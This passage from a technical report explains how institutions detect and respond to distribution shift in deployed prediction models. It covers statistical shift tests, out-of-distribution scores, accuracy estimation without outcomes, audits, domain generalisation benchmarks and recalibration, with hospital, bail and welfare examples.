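Testing features one at a time misses changes in how they combine. For example, a high pulse might once have gone with low blood pressure and no longer do so, although each measurement on its own is distributed as before. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. It needs a measure of similarity between two records, usually k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical records and close to 0 for very different ones. For m old records x and n new records x′,

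MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − 2/(mn) Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out each record's comparison with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To judge whether it is too large, an analyst shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high.

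An analyst can also train a classifier to tell old records from new ones, using half of the data for training and the other half for testing. If the old and new samples are equally large and come from the same distribution, its accuracy should be about 50%. On 1,000 held-out records, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier also identifies the records that look most clearly new, which staff can read to see what has changed.

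All three methods need a sample of the old data, which buyers seldom have. An institution can use its own first few months of records instead. It will then detect later changes, but it won't learn whether the system was unsuitable from the start.

### How many cases the tests need

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on two standard image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. They altered the collections by, for example, adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing some of the images of one class. The table shows the share of these artificial shifts that each method detected.

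| New images | Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | MMD on compressed images | Old-versus-new classifier | Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 43% | 21% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 61% | 51% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 72% | not run | 67% | 79% |

The best method compared the probabilities that an existing image classifier assigned to each class, rather than the images themselves. This is convenient for institutions because they already have the model's outputs. But even this method often missed the removal of a class, a simple form of label shift. It detected 7% of these shifts with 100 images and 40% with 1,000. Shifts that affected few images were also hard to detect. With 100 images, the method detected 64% of shifts when the researchers had altered every image and 25% when they had altered one in ten. A hospital might therefore overlook a change confined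 to one small group of patients.

The tests can also raise alarms about harmless differences. Rabanser and colleagues found a highly significant difference between the original training and test images of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which made no real difference to the classifier. Large samples make such alarms more likely. With 100,000 records in each sample and 50 features, a gap of less than 0.01 in one feature is enough to trigger an alarm, even after the Bonferroni correction.

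To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the records that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently classifies as new, then checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this required far fewer labels than checking everything. The results are from 2018 and cover only images with artificial changes, so the detection rates may not apply to hospital or court records.

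### Estimating the base rate from the flag rate

A system's outputs can also show how much the base rate has changed, if nothing else has changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients, and the clinic wants to know the real rate before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses.

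For a system that either flags a case or doesn't, let s be its sensitivity, f its false positive rate and π the base rate. The share of all cases that it flags is

r = sπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for the base rate gives

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

The hospital system from the first section has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10. If it flags 15% of patients, the estimated base rate is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 10%. If it flags 20%, the estimate is 20%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations, one for each class the model can predict.

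The method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate, as long as the model flags true cases at a clearly different rate from non-cases. With 1,000 patients, the 10% estimate above has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For a weak model with a sensitivity of 0.15 and a false positive rate of 0.08, the margin would be about 25 points, because dividing by such a small s − f magnifies chance variation in the flag rate.

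The larger risk is that s and f have themselves changed. Suppose that the base rate stays at 10%, but the non-cases now include many patients with another illness that resembles the condition, and the false positive rate rises from 0.10 to 0.156. The system then flags

0.60 × 0.10 + 0.156 × 0.90 = 20%

of patients. The formula gives a base rate of 20%, twice the true figure. It also implies that 60% of the flagged patients have the condition, when only 30% do. When the share of patients triggering Epic's sepsis alert more than doubled in the first weeks of COVID-19, a hospital using this formula would have attributed the whole increase to sepsis.

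Lipton and colleagues describe a partial check in which an analyst reweights the old labelled cases to match the estimated base rate, then tests whether their inputs resemble those of the new cases. In this example they would not, because the reweighted old patients would include too few with the other illness. The check needs the old records as well as the model's published sensitivity and specificity, and a hospital that bought its model may not have those records.

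### Scores for single unfamiliar inputs

The methods described so far compare whole samples, but an institution may also want to know whether the model is suited to a particular case. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores each input by how similar it is to the training data and flags those that score below a threshold. Researchers have developed it mainly for image classifiers.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, published in 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel used the model's own confidence. A neural network gives each class c a number f_c(x), called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The score is the highest of these probabilities:

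maximum softmax probability = max over c of exp(f_c(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

Softmax discards some information. If one image has logits of 10 and 2 and another has logits of 5 and −3, both get a probability of 0.9997 for the leading class, because only the difference between the logits counts. The energy score keeps their overall size:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_j(x))

The first image has an energy of about −10 and the second about −5. A higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Liu, Owens and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability and the energy score on a classifier of small photographs in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). With each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the maximum softmax probability accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones and the energy score 33%.

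Distance scores use h(x), the network's internal description of the input just before the final layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h(x) lies from the average μ_c of the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together (the covariance matrix Σ):

d(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

A simpler version, which *MM++* (2026) includes in its comparison, is the distance ‖h(x) − h_(k)(x)‖ to the k-th nearest training example.

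Newer tests have not shown any one method to be clearly best. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) compared 15 existing methods on four image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing ImageNet photographs from five collections of unfamiliar images.

| | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
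| Maximum softmax probability | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Energy | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Distance to nearest examples | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The energy score did better than the older softmax score on the two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and worse on the two transformers, a newer design. In *MahaVar* (2026), a new variant of the Mahalanobis distance came first on four of five unfamiliar collections, but its developers ran that comparison. *CORE* (2026) reports that distance scores vary most between network types and that scores based on logits are the most consistent. In Gursoy and Mansard's results, however, the energy score, which is based on logits, varied most of these three. An institution would therefore have to test a detector on its own model.

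These AUROCs also overstate how well the detectors would perform in practice. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the three methods in the table would have flagged between 35% and 89% of the familiar ones, depending on the network. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, even at the 35% rate a detector would flag 95 of them along with 3,465 familiar inputs.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better scores can't fully solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes. When they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from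 a cat. Confidence scores have a different weakness, since a familiar input can be hard to classify and an unfamiliar one can resemble a known class.

Li and colleagues also found that keeping only the features most useful for spotting a particular unfamiliar collection improved Mahalanobis scores by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best features for one collection made detection worse on others, so an institution would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

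The systems in the earlier sections mostly failed on inputs that looked ordinary. A detector of out-of-domain inputs might flag a corrupted patient record or a comment in a new language, but it would probably miss a plainly written essay by a second-language student, because plain writing is common in any training set.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

An institution with labelled old cases and unlabelled new ones can try to estimate the model's current accuracy directly. Importance weighting gives each old case a weight

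w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

so that kinds of input that have become more common count for more. The estimate is then the weighted share of old cases that the model classified correctly.

Suppose that 80% of the patients in a developer's test came from the emergency department, where the model was 95% accurate, and 20% came from the wards, where it was 75% accurate. Overall accuracy was 91%. If only 40% of the adopting hospital's patients are in the emergency department, the weights are 0.5 for emergency patients and 3 for ward patients, and the estimate falls to

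0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 83%

With many features, a simple table like this is not enough to calculate the weights, but the classifier that tells old records from new ones can estimate them. Importance weighting fails if the new site has kinds of patients that are missing from the old data, because there are no records of them to reweight.

Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy on new cases from the model's confidence. The analyst finds the confidence level t for which the share of old cases below t equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below t is then the estimated error rate on the new cases. If the model was wrong on 10% of old cases, and the least confident 10% had a confidence below 0.70, then t is 0.70. If 18% of the new cases are below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

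The method works only if low confidence accompanies errors in the new setting as it did in the old one. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%. With the threshold t at 0.70, the method would count that mistake as a correct answer.

### Population change or faulty data

A shift in the inputs may come from a change in the people or in how they are recorded. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit, so the recorded temperatures shift even though the weather is the same. The two causes need different responses, because retraining a model on faulty records would build the fault into it.

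Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much this matters for accuracy estimates, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, users actually became less active. In another, a failed link between two data tables set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the true F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines sensitivity and PPV.

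| | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was almost exact when the population had changed. With faulty records, it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed, because it treated active users with a recorded zero like the truly inactive users in the old data, who leave far more often. Optimal transport matches each new record to an old one and assumes that the outcomes have stayed the same, so it succeeded with faulty records and failed when the population had changed. When both changes happened together, assuming no change worked better than either method.

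Leest and colleagues propose recording faults where they arise, for example by logging which rows a failed link affected, and reproducing them in the old labelled data before reweighting it for the population. In their experiments with simulated faults, separating the effects of faults from those of population change generally improved the estimates. The method needs logs of the data pipeline, so a hospital or court that receives a vendor's finished score could not use it alone.

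### Why staff find alerts hard to interpret

Most alerts show only that a number has changed, not why. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, triggering an alert that would look the same for any of three causes. If an advertising campaign has attracted older shoppers for a week, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If someone has altered the format of the logs, the pipeline needs repair.

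The same research group ran seven focus groups with 37 people who build or oversee machine learning systems at banks, online shops and technology companies. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that faulty data was the main kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. Participants in six sessions also tracked changes in the model's predictions. They said these measures rise and fall naturally and that broad monitoring produces many false alarms. One team reduced false alarms by reacting only when several signals moved together, such as more missing values in a feature and a change in the predictions.

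Tracing a fault was mostly manual work. One team spent two weeks tracing extra false positives to a configuration change several stages earlier. Another discovered after some months that a filter had been removing a quarter of its data. Different teams often ran different parts of the system, so the people who saw the alert could not see where the problem had started. This separation is likely to cause more difficulty for a public agency whose model, data and decisions belong to separate organisations.

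*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes mapping how each quantity in a system depends on others. Staff would use the map to trace a shift to the responsible team and then to a component, and would look for an outside explanation if they found no internal fault. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and none of the focus group participants used causal maps of this kind.

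### Why input tests cannot detect a pure concept shift

Suppose that P(X) stays the same and only P(Y | X) changes. A monitoring test takes the new inputs x₁, …, xₘ, perhaps together with the old data, and either raises an alarm or does not. The new inputs come from the same distribution whether or not P(Y | X) has changed, and the old data are the same in both situations. The chance of an alarm must therefore also be the same:

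P(alarm | concept shift) = P(alarm | no shift) = the false alarm rate

Tests on the model's outputs have the same limit. A fixed model calculates its prediction, confidence and energy score from x alone, so the distributions of these values change only if the distribution of x changes. If every outcome reversed while x stayed the same, the model's accuracy could fall from 90% to 10% with no change in any of these measures.

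Text reminders for bail defendants come close to this, since they change how many people miss court but not what is on file. Often the inputs change as well, as they did during COVID-19, and a test may then raise an alarm. But the test responds only to the change in the inputs. To measure how far the outcomes have changed, an institution has to collect some outcomes.

### Local validation, silent trials and audit samples

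Local validation can begin with past cases. A university can run an AI-writing detector on essays written before ChatGPT, and a hospital can use its model to score last year's patients. This is quick, but old records may be more complete than the data available when the system is in use, and they may reflect treatment that has since changed.

In a silent trial, the system scores live cases but staff don't see the results. Mass General Brigham tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model this way for about six months. A silent trial uses the real data feed, so it can reveal faults in that feed. It also avoids the feedback loop that complicates tests of live sepsis alerts.

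Some companies in the focus groups continue a form of silent trial after launch by scoring a small share of cases without acting on the scores. Others said regulation or business risk ruled this out. Withholding a sepsis alert would be hard to justify once it is known to work, but an untested alert has no proven benefit to withhold. A silent trial helps less with bail, because no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

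Once a system is in use, an institution can draw a random audit sample and have people establish the true outcome for each case, preferably without seeing the score. To estimate the PPV within a margin d at 95% confidence, the number of flagged cases it needs is

n = 1.96² × PPV × (1 − PPV) / d²

For a PPV near 0.2 and a margin of five percentage points,

n = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246

If the base rate is 4%, a system with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.10 has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.2. It flags 12% of patients, so an audit of 246 flagged cases requires about 2,050 patients. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each flagged record would need 41 hours. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points would require four times as many flagged cases.

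The required sample size hardly depends on how many decisions the system makes. For a five-point margin, it is at most 385 whatever the PPV, so a few hundred cases would be enough for an agency that has flagged half a million people. But an agency that wants this precision for each of several groups, such as Indigenous and other prisoners, needs a sample of that size from each.

An audit of flagged cases doesn't show how many true cases the system missed. In this example, only 1.8% of unflagged patients have the condition, so a random sample of 246 unflagged patients would include four or five who have it. A more efficient audit samples more heavily from cases just below the threshold, where most missed cases probably are, and corrects for the oversampling when estimating the total number missed.

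The reviewers also have to establish the outcome independently. If they check dementia diagnoses against the same insurance codes the model was trained on, or treat a voter's failure to reply as proof that the voter isn't a citizen, they will repeat the original error.

### Complaints, appeals and journalists

People discovered most of the failures in the earlier sections without statistical monitoring. Nurses complained about sepsis alerts, a prisoner challenged his risk scores, and complaints, press reports and court cases ended Robodebt. Companies with monitoring software also depend on such reports. One focus group participant told Leest and colleagues, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", and others learned of faults from angry phone calls.

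People affected by a decision often know the true outcome before the institution does. A naturalized citizen knows that SAVE's result is wrong, and a student knows who wrote the essay. A complaint can reveal a concept shift that no test on inputs would detect. Appeals add evidence and a decision-maker who can examine it, but a tribunal's decision may correct only one case, as happened with Robodebt. Journalists can find a pattern across cases that each office sees as isolated, as ProPublica and The Texas Tribune did by asking many counties about their flagged voters.

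These reports are a biased sample of a system's errors. People complain about decisions they know have hurt them, so false positives are much more likely to surface than false negatives. A welfare recipient whose debt was set too low has no reason to object, and a patient whose sepsis the system missed may never learn that a system was used. Many people who are wrongly flagged don't complain either, because they can't understand the notice or can't afford to fight it.

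The number of complaints is also hard to interpret without the number of decisions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about crash reports for automated cars in the US. A company whose cars drive more miles will report more crashes even if its cars are no less safe, and several reports may describe the same crash. Similarly, 50 complaints amount to one for every 10 people flagged if an agency has flagged 500 people, but one for every 1,000 if it has flagged 50,000.

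Even with the right denominator, complaints give only a lower limit on the number of errors, and only if someone checks that they are justified. But one well-founded complaint about an automated rule is reason enough to audit a random sample of cases, because the rule will have treated everyone with similar records the same way.

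## Training and adapting models for new settings

Developers can help a model work in new settings by training it from the start to depend less on where its data came from. Alternatively, an institution can adapt a finished model with its own cases. In tests since 2020, adaptation has mostly worked better.

### What the alternatives to ordinary training change

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error introduced in the first section, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Every example counts equally, so a group that supplies 90% of the examples has nine times the influence of all the other groups combined. Each alternative changes this objective and makes its own assumption about the new setting.

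**Importance weighting** multiplies each error by the weight w(x) from the previous section:

minimise (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The developer needs unlabelled records from the new setting. As before, the method assumes covariate shift and that the old data include every kind of case in the new setting. In the earlier example of a hospital with more ward patients, each ward patient would count six times as much as an emergency patient. With such uneven weights, data from 1,000 patients provide only about as much information as data from 500 patients weighted equally.

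**Group distributionally robust optimisation** (group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group g has the largest:

minimise the maximum over g of (1/n_g) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over the n_g examples in group g

Suppose model A is wrong for 5% of a majority group and 40% of a minority, while model B is wrong for 10% and 15%. If the majority supplies 90% of the examples, the average error rates are 8.5% for A and 10.5% for B, so ordinary training selects A. Group DRO selects B because its highest error rate for either group is lower. In a new setting where the minority is half the population, A is wrong for 22.5% of people and B for 12.5%. Group DRO assumes that the new setting contains the same groups in different proportions, and the developer usually has to know which group each example belongs to.

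**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) splits the model into a part φ that turns each input into features and a final classifier w that turns the features into a prediction:

minimise Σ R_d(w ∘ φ) over the domains d, where w must be the best classifier for φ in every domain

Here R_d is the average error in one domain, such as one hospital. In practice, developers add a penalty that grows when different domains would need different classifiers. For example, an antibiotic order is stronger evidence of sepsis in some hospitals than in others, so the penalty would discourage the model from using it. The method assumes that relations found in all the training domains will also hold in the new one.

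**Feature alignment** makes the features look alike in every domain. A common version, CORAL, penalises differences between the domains' feature averages μ and covariance matrices C:

minimise Σ R_d(f) + λ Σ (‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²), with the second sum over pairs of domains d and e

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Alignment assumes that the same features go with the same outcomes everywhere, and it can do harm when base rates differ. If 12% of patients have sepsis at one hospital and 4% at another, any feature that identifies sepsis well should be more common at the first, and forcing the feature distributions of the two hospitals to match removes useful information.

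The penalty doesn't involve outcomes, so a developer can also apply it to unlabelled cases from the new setting. Tamang and colleagues call this "domain adaptation". They use "domain generalisation" for training without any data from the new setting.

### DomainBed and the importance of equal tuning

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods, often tested on different data and with different amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed to compare them fairly. It contains seven image collections, each divided into domains. One collection, PACS, has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each method to train models on all but one domain, then tested them on the one left out.

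The researchers tried 20 random choices of settings per test for ordinary training and for each of eight alternatives. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks in all. With settings chosen on held-back data from the training domains, ordinary training had an average accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 67.2% for CORAL, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. They also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any of the three.

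Their version of ordinary training beat the best published result on all four datasets where they compared the two. They attribute this to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning. Some advantages reported in earlier papers may therefore have come from comparing new methods with weak baselines.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail in practice even on the kind of problem it was designed for. In one collection of coloured digits, the relation between colour and label differs between domains, as IRM assumes. IRM reached 70.2% there and ordinary training 58.5%, but only when the researchers chose the settings using labelled examples from the test domain, which a developer could also have trained on. Without those examples, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%.

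### WILDS and shifts that occur in practice

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets with more realistic shifts than from photographs to cartoons. In one, for example, the model is trained on data from one group of hospitals and tested on data from another. The table shows five of the datasets. The performance measure varies by task, but higher is always better. The last four columns show performance in the new setting or for the group with the worst results.

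| Task | Familiar setting or average | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue images, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals in photographs, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use from satellites, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews, poorly served users | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
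| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Models trained in the ordinary way lost between 16 and 36 points on these tasks, and the alternatives clearly helped on only one, toxic comments. The difficulty there came from a small group within the training data, which is the kind of problem group DRO is designed for. CORAL and IRM did well on that task only because the researchers had shown the models more examples from that group. The tumour results varied by six to eight points between repeated runs, so the differences between methods there mean little.

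Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large losses, so the table doesn't show how often a change of setting does harm. They left out New York police records of pedestrians stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models predicted much less accurately for some racial groups and locations than for others, but training specifically on those groups didn't reduce the disparities. The researchers suspect that biased policing had made the records less informative, a problem that no change in the training objective can fix.

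### TableShift and the records institutions use

Banks, courts and agencies mostly work with tables of records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 tasks that use this kind of data, giving each method 100 rounds of tuning. The next table shows how much accuracy a well-tuned standard model lost on six of these tasks.

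| Prediction | What differs in the new setting | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | −34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Source of admission | −5.9 |
| Person votes in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
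| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

No method consistently beat standard models made of many decision trees. Some robust methods had smaller performance gaps between the old and new settings, but only because they did worse in the old setting. Models that were more accurate in the old setting also tended to be more accurate in the new one (correlation 0.81).

The size of the loss correlated with the change in the base rate (about 0.7). Part of this correlation is probably arithmetic, because overall accuracy depends on the base rate. Methods designed for label shift didn't close the gaps, but they had no information about the new base rate, which an adopting institution can often obtain.

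### A hospital model nine years later

A model can also end up outside its domain over time, even in the place where it was trained. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, used intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients, the most recent from 2017 to 2019. The networks predicted death, sepsis, a long stay and the need for a ventilator.

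AUROC fell the most for sepsis prediction, by 0.090. Label shift alone can't explain this, so the patients, the records or medical practice must have changed in some other way, but the researchers didn't investigate which. They also calculated what would happen to 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data | Test data | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms | Missed cases |
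|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 25 | 4 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 32 | 5 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 29 | 3 |
| 2008–2016, with feature alignment to unlabelled patients from 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 28 | 3 |
| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 23 | 4 |

Ordinary training on more recent data improved both sensitivity and specificity. Feature alignment, group DRO, IRM and the other methods in the study performed about as well as ordinary training, some slightly better and some slightly worse. All the data came from one hospital, but the result agrees with those from WILDS and DomainBed.

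### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a very broad collection of data. Such models do well on many tests that look unfamiliar, partly because their training data includes similar examples. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web images, on only natural photographs or only renditions such as drawings. Its performance on the domain left out of training fell to about the level of older models trained on ImageNet. A hospital or court can't easily find out whether a model's training data included cases like its own.

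Better starting models have helped about as much as better training objectives. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results on four DomainBed collections. With the usual network, ordinary training averaged 59.8% and the best alternative 61.9%. Ordinary training with a small transformer also reached 61.9%. IRM trailed ordinary training by 7.6 points here but by about 1.8 points on the same collections in DomainBed's own results, so its score probably still depends heavily on how researchers tune it.

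*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes an invariance method that gained two to four points on average when most of the network was frozen. But in a test on PACS photographs with the whole network trainable, it scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining several separately trained models generally beats ordinary training. Each combination in its comparison used 18 models, so this remedy takes much more computation than training one.

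*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) examined ten models that turn tissue images into features for diagnosis. All ten strongly encoded which hospital an image came from, because hospitals differ in staining and other procedures. When a classifier built on these features got the type of cancer wrong, it was often because the image resembled images of another type from the same hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later study of 20 models in which correcting both the stains and the features didn't eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

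Newer work has made progress by targeting these causes. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained pathology models further to counter differences in stain and scanner. Every model's score on a robustness index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366, reaching around 0.9. The index, described in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), measures whether images with similar features share a tissue or cancer type more often than they share a hospital. It covers 34 medical centres, but a better score doesn't guarantee more accurate diagnoses at other centres.

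### Foundation models for tables

Unlike the standard models in TableShift, foundation models for tables predict the missing outcome of a new case without further training, using a table of labelled cases that the user supplies with it. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks and found no inherent robustness. AUROC generally fell in the new setting, by 0.003 to 0.060. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested two such models on 14 datasets and describes accuracy losses ranging from negligible to catastrophic.

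The home equity loans appear in both TableShift and the study by Loza and colleagues. A standard model lost 22.6 points of accuracy on them, while the AUROC of the newer models fell by no more than 0.060. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the models kept most of their ability to rank borrowers and that the main problem was the changed base rate, which an institution can address by setting a new threshold.

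Group DRO has also had a clear success with these models. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) applied it to TabPFN-3. They estimated the groups by clustering the training cases, then trained only the 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the total) that adjust the model's attention to each labelled case. Across five datasets, average accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 47.9% to 72.6%, compared with 48.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

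The researchers defined each test group by a personal attribute and an outcome, such as women with high incomes. A model that rarely predicts the less common outcome does badly on such groups, so some of the gain may come from predicting that outcome more often, which could also be done by lowering the threshold for predicting it. The method also did less well when the researchers trained a model on one US state and tested it on another. Worst-group accuracy rose by about four points on average, but it fell from 71.9% to 66.4% when they trained on Massachusetts and tested on Michigan.

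The results from 2025 and 2026 therefore only qualify the earlier conclusion. No general-purpose training objective reliably protects a model in an unknown setting, but targeted methods can help considerably when the developer knows what will change, such as the stain on a slide or the proportions of known groups.

### Adapting without outcomes while the model is in use

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw promise in models that adapt themselves during use. In this approach, called test-time adaptation, a model learns from new inputs as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcomes. One common method adjusts the model to make its predictions on those inputs more confident. This helps if most of its confident predictions are right. But if an AI-writing detector gives an essay written by a second-language student a 90% chance of being machine-written, the adjustment pushes that prediction towards 100%.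 Repeated updates on many similar essays could make the error worse.

A milder method leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its predicted probabilities to match an estimated new base rate. Kim and colleagues' comparison included one such method, DistPFN. When they trained on Arizona and tested on Massachusetts, its worst-group accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 61.6% for unadjusted TabPFN-3. It did slightly worse than TabPFN-3 in the other two transfers between states and on average across the five main datasets (46.6% compared with 47.9%).

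Neither method can correct a pure concept shift, which leaves no trace in the inputs.

### A new threshold

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect some labelled cartoons. Hospitals and agencies would likewise find it easiest to collect labelled cases of their own, and the simplest way to use those cases is to choose a new threshold. To catch 60% of true cases, for example, a hospital lists the model's scores for patients known to have had the condition and sets the threshold so that 60% of those scores are above it.

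The hospital needs enough true cases for this. With 50 true cases, the 95% margin of error for sensitivity is about 14 percentage points. If the base rate is 2%, finding 50 takes about 2,500 patients with known outcomes. A new threshold changes who gets flagged, but it doesn't improve the ranking or correct the percentages that staff see.

### Recalibration and the prior correction

Recalibration corrects the percentages. The analyst takes local cases with known outcomes and fits a line on the log-odds scale, where p is the original prediction and q the corrected one:

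log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b log(p / (1 − p))

The number a raises or lowers all predictions together. A value of b below 1 brings extreme predictions closer to the middle. As long as b is positive, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. Recalibration could have corrected the Static-99R norms that predicted twice the observed rate of reoffending for White men, but it could not have improved the tool's weak ability to rank Indigenous men by risk.

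If only the base rate has changed, the analyst can work out the correction without fitting anything. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the outcome given the input are

P(Y = 1 | X) / P(Y = 0 | X) = [P(X | Y = 1) / P(X | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Under label shift, the first factor on the right stays the same and only the base rate π changes. This gives b = 1 and

a = log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_old / (1 − π_old))

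Suppose that prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, as between the two hospitals in the first section. Then

a = log(0.02 / 0.98) − log(0.10 / 0.90) = −3.89 + 2.20 = −1.69

A prediction of 0.40 has log-odds of −0.41. The corrected log-odds are −2.10, or a probability of 0.11, which matches the share of flagged patients at the second hospital who had the condition. With more than two outcomes, the analyst multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of that outcome's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *TAFFY* (2026) uses this relation to create practice data with label shift for a tabular model.

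For a yes-or-no decision, the correction has the same effect as changing the threshold. A doctor who wants to act when the true risk is above 10% would need to act when the original prediction is above about 38%.

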